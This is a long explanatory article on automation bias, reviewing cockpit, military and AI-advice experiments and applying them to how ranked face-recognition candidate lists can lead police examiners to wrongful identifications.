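# Automation bias and ranked candidate lists: how computer suggestions lead to wrongful identification

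## What automation bias is and how a computer search names a suspect

A police examiner wants to identify a man in a blurred still from a shop's security camera. She submits the image to a face recognition system, and a few seconds later her screen shows twenty photographs of known people, with the face most like the blurred one at the top. The system returns twenty faces whether or not the man is among them, and the examiner has to pick one of them or nobody.

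Automation bias is the tendency to use a computer's output as a substitute for weighing other evidence. For this examiner, it would mean choosing the top photograph because it is ranked first, without properly checking whether the ears and jaw match. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) similarly defines it as over-reliance on an automated system, which can persist even when other information contradicts the system. The idea comes from research on aircraft cockpits, but it applies wherever a person makes the final decision about a machine's suggestion.

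Skitka's report to NASA on that research, *Automation*, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A person makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the computer did not point it out. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong computer suggestion that available evidence contradicts, either without checking that evidence or after discounting it.

These definitions were developed for aids that give warnings, and commission errors fit a list of faces more easily than omission errors do. An examiner makes a commission error by picking the top face even though it has a large mole on the cheek and the man in the image plainly has none. An omission error can occur when the man is in the database but ranks forty-second, and the list stops at twenty. An examiner who then concludes that the police have no photograph of him has missed it because the computer did not show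 it. Commission errors matter far more for wrongful identification, because the list always contains twenty faces and the examiner therefore always has a suggestion to accept.

Complacency, which writers often conflate with automation bias, means monitoring an automated system too little. It arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments on both. Experts show it as well as beginners, and simple practice does not prevent it. An examiner who glances at the candidate list between phone calls is complacent, but one who studies it closely for an hour can still show automation bias by relying on the ranking to settle every doubt.

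Relying on a computer is often sensible and is not in itself a bias. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a pooled analysis of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average. Face searches can also be very accurate. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, report in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) that the leading 2023 algorithms have a 99.9% success rate when they search 12 million police photographs for someone who is in the collection. That figure applies to formally posed photographs of cooperative subjects, and accuracy falls sharply without those conditions. Whether reliance is justified therefore depends on the image and on what else the examiner could have checked, and a wrong outcome does not by itself prove bias.

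People also make the opposite mistake of trusting computers too little. Dietvorst and colleagues use the term algorithm aversion for preferring a human forecaster to a better algorithm. They found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. They give the example of a driver who excuses his own bad choice of route but stops trusting the GPS when it makes the same one. An investigator who has seen a search produce the wrong man could likewise dismiss good leads afterwards. General distrust of computers is therefore a poor remedy for automation bias. The examiner needs to know which part of the work the computer has done.

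### From a blurred image to a lead

Most people know face recognition from unlocking their phones. This is verification, in which the software compares a live face with one stored face. In an identification search, the software compares an unknown face with a whole database. The *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), a joint review by the US homeland security and justice departments and the White House science office, describes identification as the kind of face recognition that federal police use most.

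The search starts from the probe, which is the image of the unknown person. The software finds the face in it, straightens and crops it, and shrinks it to a square, often only 112 pixels on a side. A neural network then turns the pixels into a list of numbers called the template. Developers train the network on large collections of labelled photographs so that two pictures of the same person give similar templates despite changes in lighting, expression or age. The National Academies point out that skin pores and single hairs disappear at this resolution, and that algorithms typically do not use scars and moles.

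On the other side stands the gallery, the database of known people, with a template and usually a name for each. To compare two templates the software treats them as arrows in a space of many dimensions and measures the distance or the angle between them. One such measure, for a probe template p and a gallery template g, is the cosine of the angle:

s = (p · g) / (|p| |g|)

It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge. Developers convert the result to their own scale, generally by a method they keep secret, to produce the similarity score.

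In the simplest design, the software repeats this comparison for every entry in the gallery, sorts the entries by score and returns the highest ones as a candidate list. NPL, Britain's national measurement laboratory, names two settings that control how many it returns: the number of top matches, and a threshold score below which the system returns nothing. Criminal investigators usually search without a threshold, so the system returns a full list whether or not the gallery contains the person. The FBI's system returns between two and fifty photographs, as the requesting agency chooses, with a default of twenty. According to an affidavit on the website of the US defence lawyers' association, NACDL (2019), the New York police's lists had 200 or more candidates.

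The cut-off matters most when the probe is poor. The National Academies describe a heavily blurred photograph that testers searched against 12 million others. Only two of the algorithms found the man, one ranking him sixteenth and the other forty-second, so a list of twenty would have included him in only one case. Investigators value these searches because they can find one man among 12 million even from a photograph this poor. But even in the better result, fifteen wrong people ranked above him, and a human reviewer would have had to reject them all.

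Garvie (2023) explains in an article for defence lawyers that the officer who ran the search then reviews the candidates and decides which photograph, if any, is a likely match. A good reviewer can add a great deal because she can work from the full-size pictures. A scar visible in one photograph and absent from the other may settle the matter, and the computer probably never took it into account. Automation bias is harmful in a face search because an examiner who relies on the ranking instead of making her own comparison misses evidence that did not go into the ranking. The reviewer may also be untrained and short of time.

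If she does choose someone, the result is an investigative lead, which is a reason to look into that person. Other evidence must then confirm or refute the lead. FBI policy forbids police from acting on the candidate photographs alone. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Facial Recognition FRS Privacy Policy* likewise allows the center's staff to share a search result only as a lead.

Fingerprint searches work the same way. An examiner enters an unknown print, receives a ranked list of similar prints from known people, and decides which of them matches, if any (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*). Ballistic databases, which hold images of the marks that guns leave on cartridge cases, also return ranked candidates for an examiner to compare.

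### Why a score of 93 out of 100 is not a 93% chance

Some systems show the reviewer a score beside each face. According to the NACDL affidavit, one system may display "Match 96.03%" while another displays a whole number such as 535 with no stated maximum. The percentage is easy to mistake for a probability, but it is no more a probability than the 535 is.

Scores are hard to interpret partly because systems use different scales. The National Academies list systems whose scores run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100, from 0 to 19,000 and from 2 to 3, and no standard defines what a given value means. Developers also distribute scores differently within the range. Some systems give nearly all pairs of the same person scores near the top and nearly all pairs of different people scores near the bottom, while others produce a smooth distribution with a single peak. A score of 93 may therefore indicate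 a strong resemblance in one company's product and a mediocre one in another's. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because a bad photograph of the right person can score as low as a good photograph of a stranger.

The chance that a high-scoring candidate is the right man also depends on how many other people the computer compared with the probe, and on whether the right man was in the gallery at all. The score for a pair of photographs doesn't account for either, and it still wouldn't if every company used the same scale.

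Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that a photograph of a different person reaches 93 once in 100,000 comparisons, that a photograph of the right person reaches it nine times in ten, and that there is an even chance that the right person is in the gallery. With a million people in the gallery, about 10 wrong people will score 93 or more in each search. The right person will do so in 0.45 of searches on average (half of 0.9). Over many such searches, then, the share of entries at 93 or above that show the right person is

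0.45 / (0.45 + 10) ≈ 4%.

If the gallery holds only 10,000 people, the expected number of wrong people at that score drops to 0.1. The same calculation then gives 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%, for the same two photographs and the same score of 93.

Reading the score as the chance that the candidate is the right person is close to what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. This is the mistake of confusing the chance that an innocent person would match this well with the chance that a person who matches this well is innocent. In the million-person gallery, the first chance is 1 in 100,000, which sounds like near-certain guilt, but the second is about 96%. *How Does Facial Recognition Work?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, attributes the excessive authority people often give similarity scores to this fallacy.

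Engineers can convert scores into probabilities if they have a large set of photo pairs known to show the same person or different people, and if those pairs resemble the photographs in the case. They also need an estimate of how likely a match was before the search. A raw score on a reviewer's screen has not been converted this way, and the National Academies warn that operators who treat a score as strong can prejudice the human review.

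### Three sources of error

This kind of search can lead to a wrongful identification for three separate reasons, and a safeguard against one may not protect against the others.

The search is designed to find look-alikes, and it does so even when the person sought is not in the gallery. Every choice from the resulting "culprit-absent" list is wrong. The National Academies describe a demonstration in which testers hid a woman's photograph among 12 million pictures of unrelated people and searched with a photograph of her sister. Every algorithm ranked the woman first. Larger galleries make the problem somewhat worse because they are likely to contain closer look-alikes, just as the tallest person in a crowd of 10,000 is likely to be taller than the tallest in a crowd of 1,000. Fingerprint examiners use the term "close non-match" for a print from a different person that is similar enough to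 mislead a careful examiner. Someone who ignores the ranking and patiently compares every candidate can still be misled by one, and that mistake is not automation bias.

The rank or score can also sway the reviewer. Automation bias can make a face seem more like the probe because it is listed first or has a score of 98 beside it. An agency can try to reduce this influence by shuffling the list and hiding the scores, but the look-alikes will still be on the list.

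Later evidence can repeat the first mistake while seeming to confirm it. Suppose a detective shows a witness the candidate's photograph among pictures of five other men. The computer picked the candidate out of millions because he resembles the culprit, whose face the witness remembers. If he is innocent, the witness is much more likely to choose him than an innocent suspect whom the police found through a fingerprint or a phone record. A second examiner who knows the first one's conclusion can be similarly misled, so in blind verification the second examiner isn't told it. A checklist for lawyers from Courthouse Libraries BC, in Canada, includes the questions of whether a second reviewer verified the match blind and whether an eyewitness was the only corroboration.

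## The cockpit experiments: missed events and wrong instructions followed

Much of the evidence that a computer's suggestion can lead people to go against what they see in front of them comes from simulated flying. In a NASA-funded study published in 1999, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students, one at a time, on a screen that simulated some of the work of flying an airliner.

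The students' main job was to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick, which took constant attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and other buttons when any of four gauges went into the red. The eight flights, each about eight minutes long, included 100 of these events. Half the students worked from the map and gauges alone. The other half also had an automated aid, which used messages in one corner of the screen to announce the event and the button to press. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges never were.

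The researchers had planned the aid's mistakes. It displayed nothing for six events and a wrong instruction, which the map or the gauges contradicted, for another six. The aid was therefore 94% reliable both at announcing events and in its instructions.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct message | 83.03 correct | 71.85 correct |
| 6 with no message | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
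| 6 with a wrong instruction | 3.92 followed | no instruction to follow |
| All 100 | 88.67 correct | 83.68 correct |

The six events without a message were easy to notice, since students without the aid missed almost none of them. Students with the aid missed about two in five (omission errors). They also followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions (commission errors). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

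Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost about six on the twelve where the aid was wrong. Someone who followed the aid exactly and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88, and the students averaged 88.67. They responded correctly to five or six of the twelve events the aid got wrong, but they also got about five events wrong when its message was correct. An employer who looked only at the totals would see that the aid had helped, but not that errors had shifted toward the events where the computer was wrong.

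### Whether the students trusted the aid too much

On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. Asked afterwards, they estimated that it had announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, when both figures were 94%. A student who believed that nearly one instruction in five was wrong, and that the gauges were always right, had good reason to check the gauges. Overestimating the aid's reliability therefore can't explain why the average student followed most of the wrong instructions.

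Trust may still help to explain why some students made more errors than others. Students followed more of the wrong instructions if they thought the aid made them more accurate (a correlation of 0.59) or felt it had taken over responsibility for watching the map and gauges (0.66). Those who estimated that more of its instructions were wrong followed fewer of the wrong ones (−0.44). Skitka's commentary describes this last result as if the students who rated the aid most reliable had made the fewest errors, but the table in the same report shows the opposite.

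These correlations are hard to interpret because the students answered the questions after the flights. A student who caught the aid giving several wrong instructions would naturally estimate that it gave many, so a low estimate of the aid's accuracy could result from careful checking rather than cause it. The link with responsibility is more suggestive, because a person can hand over a job to a machine without thinking it is especially good at it.

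### A second person, training and a reminder to check

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person helping to watch the screen would reduce errors made with the aid. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed the buttons while the co-pilot helped to watch the screen and did multiplication problems in between. The pairs missed as many unannounced events as the people flying alone, and followed as many wrong instructions.

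When two people see the same message on a shared screen, each can assume the other is checking it. This experiment did not test blind verification, which is a different arrangement.

The researchers also varied the training. They told some students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and others that they must. A third group was told to check and also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong instructions, the first group followed 3.84 on average and the second 3.31, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The third group followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group but still more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

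None of the training reduced the number of missed events. A trained person can check a wrong instruction, but when a message is missing, nothing prompts them to look.

Half the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction, but it made no difference. Because the word appeared with both correct and incorrect instructions, it didn't indicate which ones needed checking. A standard warning on every face search result has the same weakness.

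### Professional pilots

Students have little experience and little at stake, so it matters whether trained pilots do the same. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (*Automation Bias*, 1998) had professional pilots fly a simulator with modern computerised displays. During one flight, the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. According to the trade publication Aviation Today, nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

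The pilots evidently knew the right rule but did not apply it. Some may not have realised this, because Mosier and colleagues found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never been there. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on asking people to justify a choice afterwards. A face examiner, for example, could sincerely report that the ears matched when she is remembering what a match ought to look like.

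The pilot study had no group working without the alert system. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an earlier simulator study that offers a better comparison. When an electronic checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, 75% did so. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake without a computer misleading them, so not every wrong choice made with a computer's help is caused by the computer.

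Mosier and colleagues also found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this by looking back through the results, so it may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments. The finding is weak support for the idea that an agency can make reviewers careful by having them sign for their decisions.

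### Not looking, or looking without taking it in

A person who follows a wrong instruction may not have checked the gauges, or may have checked them and decided to believe the computer anyway. The cockpit results don't show which happened, so Skitka ran three more studies in which participants didn't have to look for anything.

In the first, 70 students imagined flying a plane after hearing a loud bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Skitka told the students how reliable each source was, varied the figures over 18 versions of the story, and asked each time which engine they would turn off. She scored a choice for the computer as +1 and a choice for the gauges as −1. The average was 0.01, which is almost neutral. Students mostly chose the more reliable source, and they had no significant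 preference when the two were equally reliable.

Similar stories about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor produced averages of −0.01 and 0.04. In these two, only one source indicated a need for action, and students tended to favour that source whether it was the computer or the gauges. In the reactor story, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one. The cockpit aid's messages were nearly always instructions to act, so some of the apparent obedience to it may be a preference for action.

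Skitka concluded that people in the cockpit experiments had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looked at them and dismissed them. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because students deciding about an imaginary fire, with the reliability of each source written out for them, may weigh evidence better than they would while also steering.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a more direct test. Their volunteers, all engineering students, ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed faults. To check a diagnosis, they had to click on each reading, so the experimenters could record which ones each person opened. When the aid first gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 people followed it. Only seven of them had skipped some checks. The other eleven had opened every reading they needed,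 and the readings plainly contradicted the aid.

People who caught the wrong diagnosis spent much longer than usual on readings that contradicted it. Those who missed it despite opening contradictory readings spent no longer on them than usual, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking but not seeing". In a second experiment, they stopped the simulation straight after the decision and asked people what they had seen. They concluded that people can follow a wrong diagnosis because they have not finished checking, because they have looked without taking the information in, or because they have understood it and overruled it.

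This weakens Skitka's conclusion. It also means that in a face search, a log showing that an examiner opened all twenty photographs is evidence that she looked at them but doesn't prove that she compared them.

Parasuraman and Manzey had already proposed in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that the common factor is attention. On this account, a person with an aid gradually gives less attention to the raw information, because other tasks also need attention and the aid is usually right. This shift leads to both omission and commission errors, and complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of it.

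Manzey and colleagues describe how such a shift can reinforce itself. Each time a person skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one becomes easier. A visible failure has the opposite effect, and in their experiments this effect was stronger than that of good experience. This would explain how the students in the flight simulator could rate the aid below its true reliability and still neglect the gauges. Usually nothing went wrong when they didn't check, and their checking habits depended on that experience.

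Automation bias can also occur without competing tasks. A review that Jovchevski and colleagues cite found it in people with only one task to do, including doctors reading scans. An examiner reviewing a single search in a quiet office can therefore be affected too.

### Whether it is rational to follow an aid that is usually right

Someone could object that none of this is a bias. Checking takes effort, and since the aid is right 94% of the time, a sensible person saves that effort for something else. The flight simulator results support this objection. Blindly obeying the aid would have scored 88, while students working alone scored 83.68, so a student who could only do one or the other would have done better to obey it.

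But the students could use both the aid and the gauges, which were on the same screen, directly below the aid's messages. If the aided students had handled the twelve faulty events as well as the unaided students did, they would have scored about 95. The aided students steered no better than the others in the joystick task, which took most of their attention, and they reported the same effort and difficulty. There is therefore no sign that they used whatever attention they saved by not checking the gauges. They also overestimated how often the aid was wrong, so by their own estimates checking was more worthwhile than it really was.

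Another version of the objection is that an expert who has already reached an answer but is unsure of it may be wise to change it to match a good system's. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI advice. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert dropped an independent judgment for the AI's. The change improved the answer 29 times and spoiled a correct one 38 times. Deferring did slightly more harm than good, and an individual expert could not have known in advance whether it would help.

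Jovchevski and colleagues reply to the objection that what matters is how well a person's reliance tracks the system's actual performance, regardless of her self-confidence. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant is creditworthy. He then accepts an AI system's high-risk rating, even though he knows that the system's data include too few people with irregular incomes, like this applicant. His mistake is a good example of bias because he ignored a known reason for doubt, and it would have been the same mistake if the applicant had later defaulted.

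The objection therefore holds where checking takes a lot of time or effort, or where the person has no better information than the computer, but not where the person can check easily and has a specific reason to do so. An examiner with an hour and two full-size photographs can usually check easily and has such a reason, and naming the wrong person does much more harm than missing a waypoint.

### Checking the work of current AI

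The flight simulator ran on a 1990s personal computer, and people may treat modern AI differently. The largest recent experiment is *Bias in the Loop* by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025; final version in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, April 2026). They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures taken from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "the 2020 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on the same task.

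The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. The researchers scored only the remaining seven, four of which were wrong. People judged about two-thirds of those seven correctly. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

That last figure may mostly reflect a difficult question rather than automation bias. In one table, the AI's figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know the rules, and only 21% of people gave the right answer. Most people rejected the AI's correct suggestion, which is the opposite of automation bias. The experiment also had no unaided group like Skitka's students, who missed only 0.18 of six events, so we can't tell how many of the same errors people would have made on their own.

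The study gives better evidence on what makes people accept wrong suggestions. Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one of the AI's figures as wrong. They let more of the AI's errors through but also rejected fewer of its correct figures, so their accuracy hardly changed (68%, against 66% for the other participants). This is consistent with people avoiding effort. A face search has a similar imbalance if an examiner must write a justification for rejecting each candidate but can accept one with a click.

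A week before the experiment, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong suggestions. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Because the survey came first, participants' errors could not have influenced their answers, which was possible in Skitka's study. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect.

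People whose first three suggested figures were wrong treated the next seven much like people whose first three were right. This seems to contradict the strong effect of failures that Manzey and colleagues found. One possible reason is that people have to notice a mistake before it can make them more careful. An examiner who never learns that one of her leads was wrong is in the same position as someone who has only seen the system succeed.

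Other recent work suggests that labelling advice as coming from AI can make people more likely to follow it. Jovchevski and colleagues report a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing the stranger's past choices. Among those who had judged the stranger very likely to let them down, only 6% cooperated without advice. When advice labelled as AI told them to cooperate, 44% did, while advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. These people had already seen the contrary evidence and judged it correctly, so a failure to look can't explain what they did. Skitka's students had shown no such preference for the computer in her imaginary emergencies, but she had told them exactly how reliable it was.

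Automation bias has therefore persisted beyond the old cockpit displays, though the results from the pathologists and the cooperation game are better evidence of that than the emissions tables. More accurate systems do not necessarily remove it, because people may check less as failures become rarer and so be less prepared to catch the few errors that remain.

### One instruction and twenty faces

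All these aids offered one suggestion at a time, which a person could accept or reject. A candidate list, like some military decision aids, offers several at once. At most one of the twenty people on an examiner's list is the man in the blurred still, so she must reject at least nineteen however much she relies on the computer. Relying on it too much would mean favouring the candidates near the top, or assuming that the right man must be on the list.

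The examiner also has nothing like the students' gauges, which they knew were right whenever the aid disagreed. She has two photographs, one of them blurred, and may be unable to tell whether a shadow on the jaw is a scar. The students followed two-thirds of the wrong instructions, but because of this difference, that figure can't be used to estimate how often examiners choose a wrong face. None of these experiments changed the order of a list of options either, so they don't show whether a face is more likely to be chosen because it is listed first.

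## Military and intelligence decision aids: a single recommendation or a list of options

Some military decision aids give the user several options, so they resemble a face search more closely than the cockpit aid did. An officer deciding which missile to send against a new target might get an unranked list, a ranked list or a single recommendation. The experiments suggest that the number of options matters less than whether the computer ranks them. An examiner with twenty faces may therefore be no more careful, and no safer, than one with a single alert.

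### Redirecting a missile in flight

Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested ranked advice for the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile then still in design that an operator could redirect after launch. The Navy expected that it might fire as many as 128 in one strike. If a hidden anti-aircraft launcher revealed itself by transmitting, the operator would have to decide quickly which missile to divert to it.

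Cummings and Guerlain used an existing ten-level scale of automation to plan the computer's part in that decision. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a complete set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. From level 5 it also carries out its suggestion, at first only with human approval, and at level 10 it acts alone. A face search that picks twenty candidates from a million photographs is roughly at level 3, and an alert about one person is at level 4.

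For the experiment, 64 students at the University of Virginia trained for about an hour and a half and then worked from a printed table with a row for each missile and a column for each target. The table showed how much time was left to divert each suitable missile. Every student made one choice from the table alone and another from a table with circles that ranked three possible missiles from white (a poor fit) to black (the best fit). Half the students also had intelligence that the computer had not used and that made its recommendation wrong.

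Students chose significantly faster with the circles but were no more accurate overall. Those given a wrong recommendation made more mistakes than those given a correct one, but took no longer to choose, even though the circles conflicted with their instructions. Like some volunteers in Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiments, they may have looked at the conflicting information without taking it in.

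This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears. The students with a wrong recommendation had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, which might have led to more mistakes even without the circles. Cummings and Guerlain also used a statistical test designed for paired answers from the same people, but different students received the correct and wrong recommendations. They acknowledge that the test does not establish cause and effect.

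They nevertheless left the recommendations out of their next prototype. The computer would find suitable missiles, and the operator would choose among them without a ranking. Finding them means checking fuel and warheads against fixed rules, which is tedious for a person with 128 missiles to consider. Choosing the best one may depend on information the computer doesn't have, such as an intelligence report that another target will probably appear soon.

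### Ranked and unranked lists

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared a ranked list with a single recommendation, which Cummings and Guerlain did not do. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes the experiment, a simulated battle in which participants looked at a map of enemy and friendly units, identified the most dangerous enemy and chose a friendly unit to attack it. The computer gave one of four kinds of help, and its advice was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

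| Help from the computer | Accuracy when the advice was right | Accuracy when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unranked list of possible pairings, with distances and similar facts | Smallest gain | No significant fall |
| Ranked list of all possible pairings | Larger gain | Steep fall |
| The three best pairings | Larger still | Steep fall |
| The single best pairing | Largest gain | Steep fall |

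The second row is the most relevant to face searches. Participants' accuracy fell steeply when the computer ranked a wrong pairing first, even though the list contained every possible pairing, including the right one.

Parasuraman and his co-authors attribute the difference to who evaluates the options. Users given an unranked list must judge each option themselves, with the facts they need in view. When the computer ranks the options, it has already judged them, and the facts behind the ranking may be hidden. Users may also stop thinking of options that the computer has not offered.

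Accuracy fell more after wrong advice when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%. This fits the idea that people check less as failures become rarer.

Two older experiments had similar results. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury gave people in an air-defence exercise either facts about a target or a recommended identification. Wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong facts. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), whose work Cummings and Guerlain summarise, tested pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots with an aid did better than pilots without one when its advice was accurate, and worse when it was not. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should display the state of the aircraft and leave the choice of action to the pilot.

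That recommendation has a cost, because rankings and single recommendations also gave the largest gains when they were right, and they made decisions faster. Suppose that adding a ranking raises accuracy by an amount g when the ranking is right and lowers it by an amount l when it is wrong. If it is right in a proportion r of cases, it improves accuracy on average when

r × g > (1 − r) × l.

If an aid is right 80% of the time, the ranking is worthwhile as long as the loss when it is wrong is less than four times the gain when it is right. At 60%, the loss must be less than one and a half times the gain. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Where a wrong choice could lead to an innocent person's arrest, an agency might sensibly accept slower decisions and fewer correct matches to avoid it.

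The comparison with a face search is also imperfect because the participants always had a right answer to find, whereas an examiner's list may not include the culprit.

### Showing when the advice may be wrong

Designers who want to keep the recommendation can instead help the user see when to doubt it. Rovira, Cross and colleagues (2014) tested this approach in *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*. Their 17 participants redirected surveillance assets, such as drones, at short notice and replanned the assets' routes. They did this without an aid, with an aid that was right 80% of the time, and with a version of that aid that also displayed the conditions affecting its recommendation's reliability.

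When the aid was right, participants achieved better surveillance coverage than by hand, but their performance suffered when it was wrong. The extra display recovered some of that loss. The experiment had 17 participants, so it gives only a rough idea of how much the display helped.

This display changed with the situation, unlike the "Verify" label in Skitka's flight simulator. The equivalent in a face search might be a notice that the probe image is too blurred, or the head turned too far, for the score to be reliable.

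A display of this kind differs from an explanation of why the computer prefers its answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, note that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti's 2025 review, which they cite, found that the most effective designs get people to check the output themselves. A face examiner told that the computer matched "the eyes and jawline" could become more confident without having compared either.

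### Cadets at West Point and the general public

Most of the experiments so far used small groups, but *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The task had only two possible answers, so it is closer to an alert than to a candidate list.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more under time limits of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice and then could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and the researchers described the source as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The advice was right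 or wrong at random. Because participants answered before they saw the advice, the researchers could tell when it had led someone to abandon a correct answer.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little more tended to rely on it too much. This tendency levelled off among people with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. However, even the group with the most background may not have real expertise, since only 25 of the 9,000 people surveyed answered the knowledge questions about AI correctly.

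They argued that the general public was a fair stand-in for military personnel because there was no reason to think the two groups would identify aircraft differently. The later study with Samotin gives a reason to think they would. 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task in May 2025. Kahn and her co-authors compared them with 702 people from the original 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

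The main analysis covered the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer by eye. In rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on that advice 9.0% of the time, and cadets did so 3.9% of the time. These rates are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues also analyzed only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for differences between the groups, and estimated that the public followed it 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. On both measures, the cadets' rate was less than half the public's.

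Some of the public's switching may have been reasonable, because people who are guessing have little evidence of their own to weigh against the advice. In the practice rounds, members of the public were right only 52% of the time, barely above chance, while the cadets were right 77% of the time. The gap in switching between the two groups remains after adjusting for practice scores, so skill at the task probably doesn't explain all of it.

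Military education might explain the rest. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and they scored higher than the public on every measure of AI background. But once the researchers adjusted for which group people belonged to, neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot show whether the cadets did better because of their military training, because the academy selects a particular kind of student or because they took the exercise more seriously.

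The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The young people in the public sample paid little attention to either factor. An examiner who behaved like the cadets would want to know how the search software had performed on photographs as poor as the one she was examining.

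Kahn and colleagues also report results on algorithm aversion, which are harder to accept. By their count, the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of rounds and the cadets in 44.4%. They conclude that people are much more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice, and that whatever helped the cadets avoid following bad advice did not stop them from rejecting good advice.

The study defined following the advice as switching to it, and the totals suggest that it also counted people who had no need to switch. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in all. AI advice came in four of the nine versions of a round, so they should have received it about 524 times. The analysis includes 516 cases, too close to that number for it to have excluded the many rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy plane, and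 then learned that the AI agreed, would apparently have counted as rejecting correct advice. If so, most of the supposed aversion to AI advice may be agreement with it. The experiment is useful evidence about wrong advice, but it can't show how often people turned down advice that would have corrected a mistake.

### When the organisation decides how much to rely on the computer

Individual care has a limited effect if an organisation expects its staff to accept the computer's answer. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles, can identify threats automatically and can fire without human input, but the two services have used them very differently.

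The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said that its training emphasised rote drills at the expense of judgment. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units twice mistook coalition aircraft for threats, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, in which it identified and prioritised threats but a person decided whether to fire. In those cases, the operator approved the attack on a wrongly identified target.

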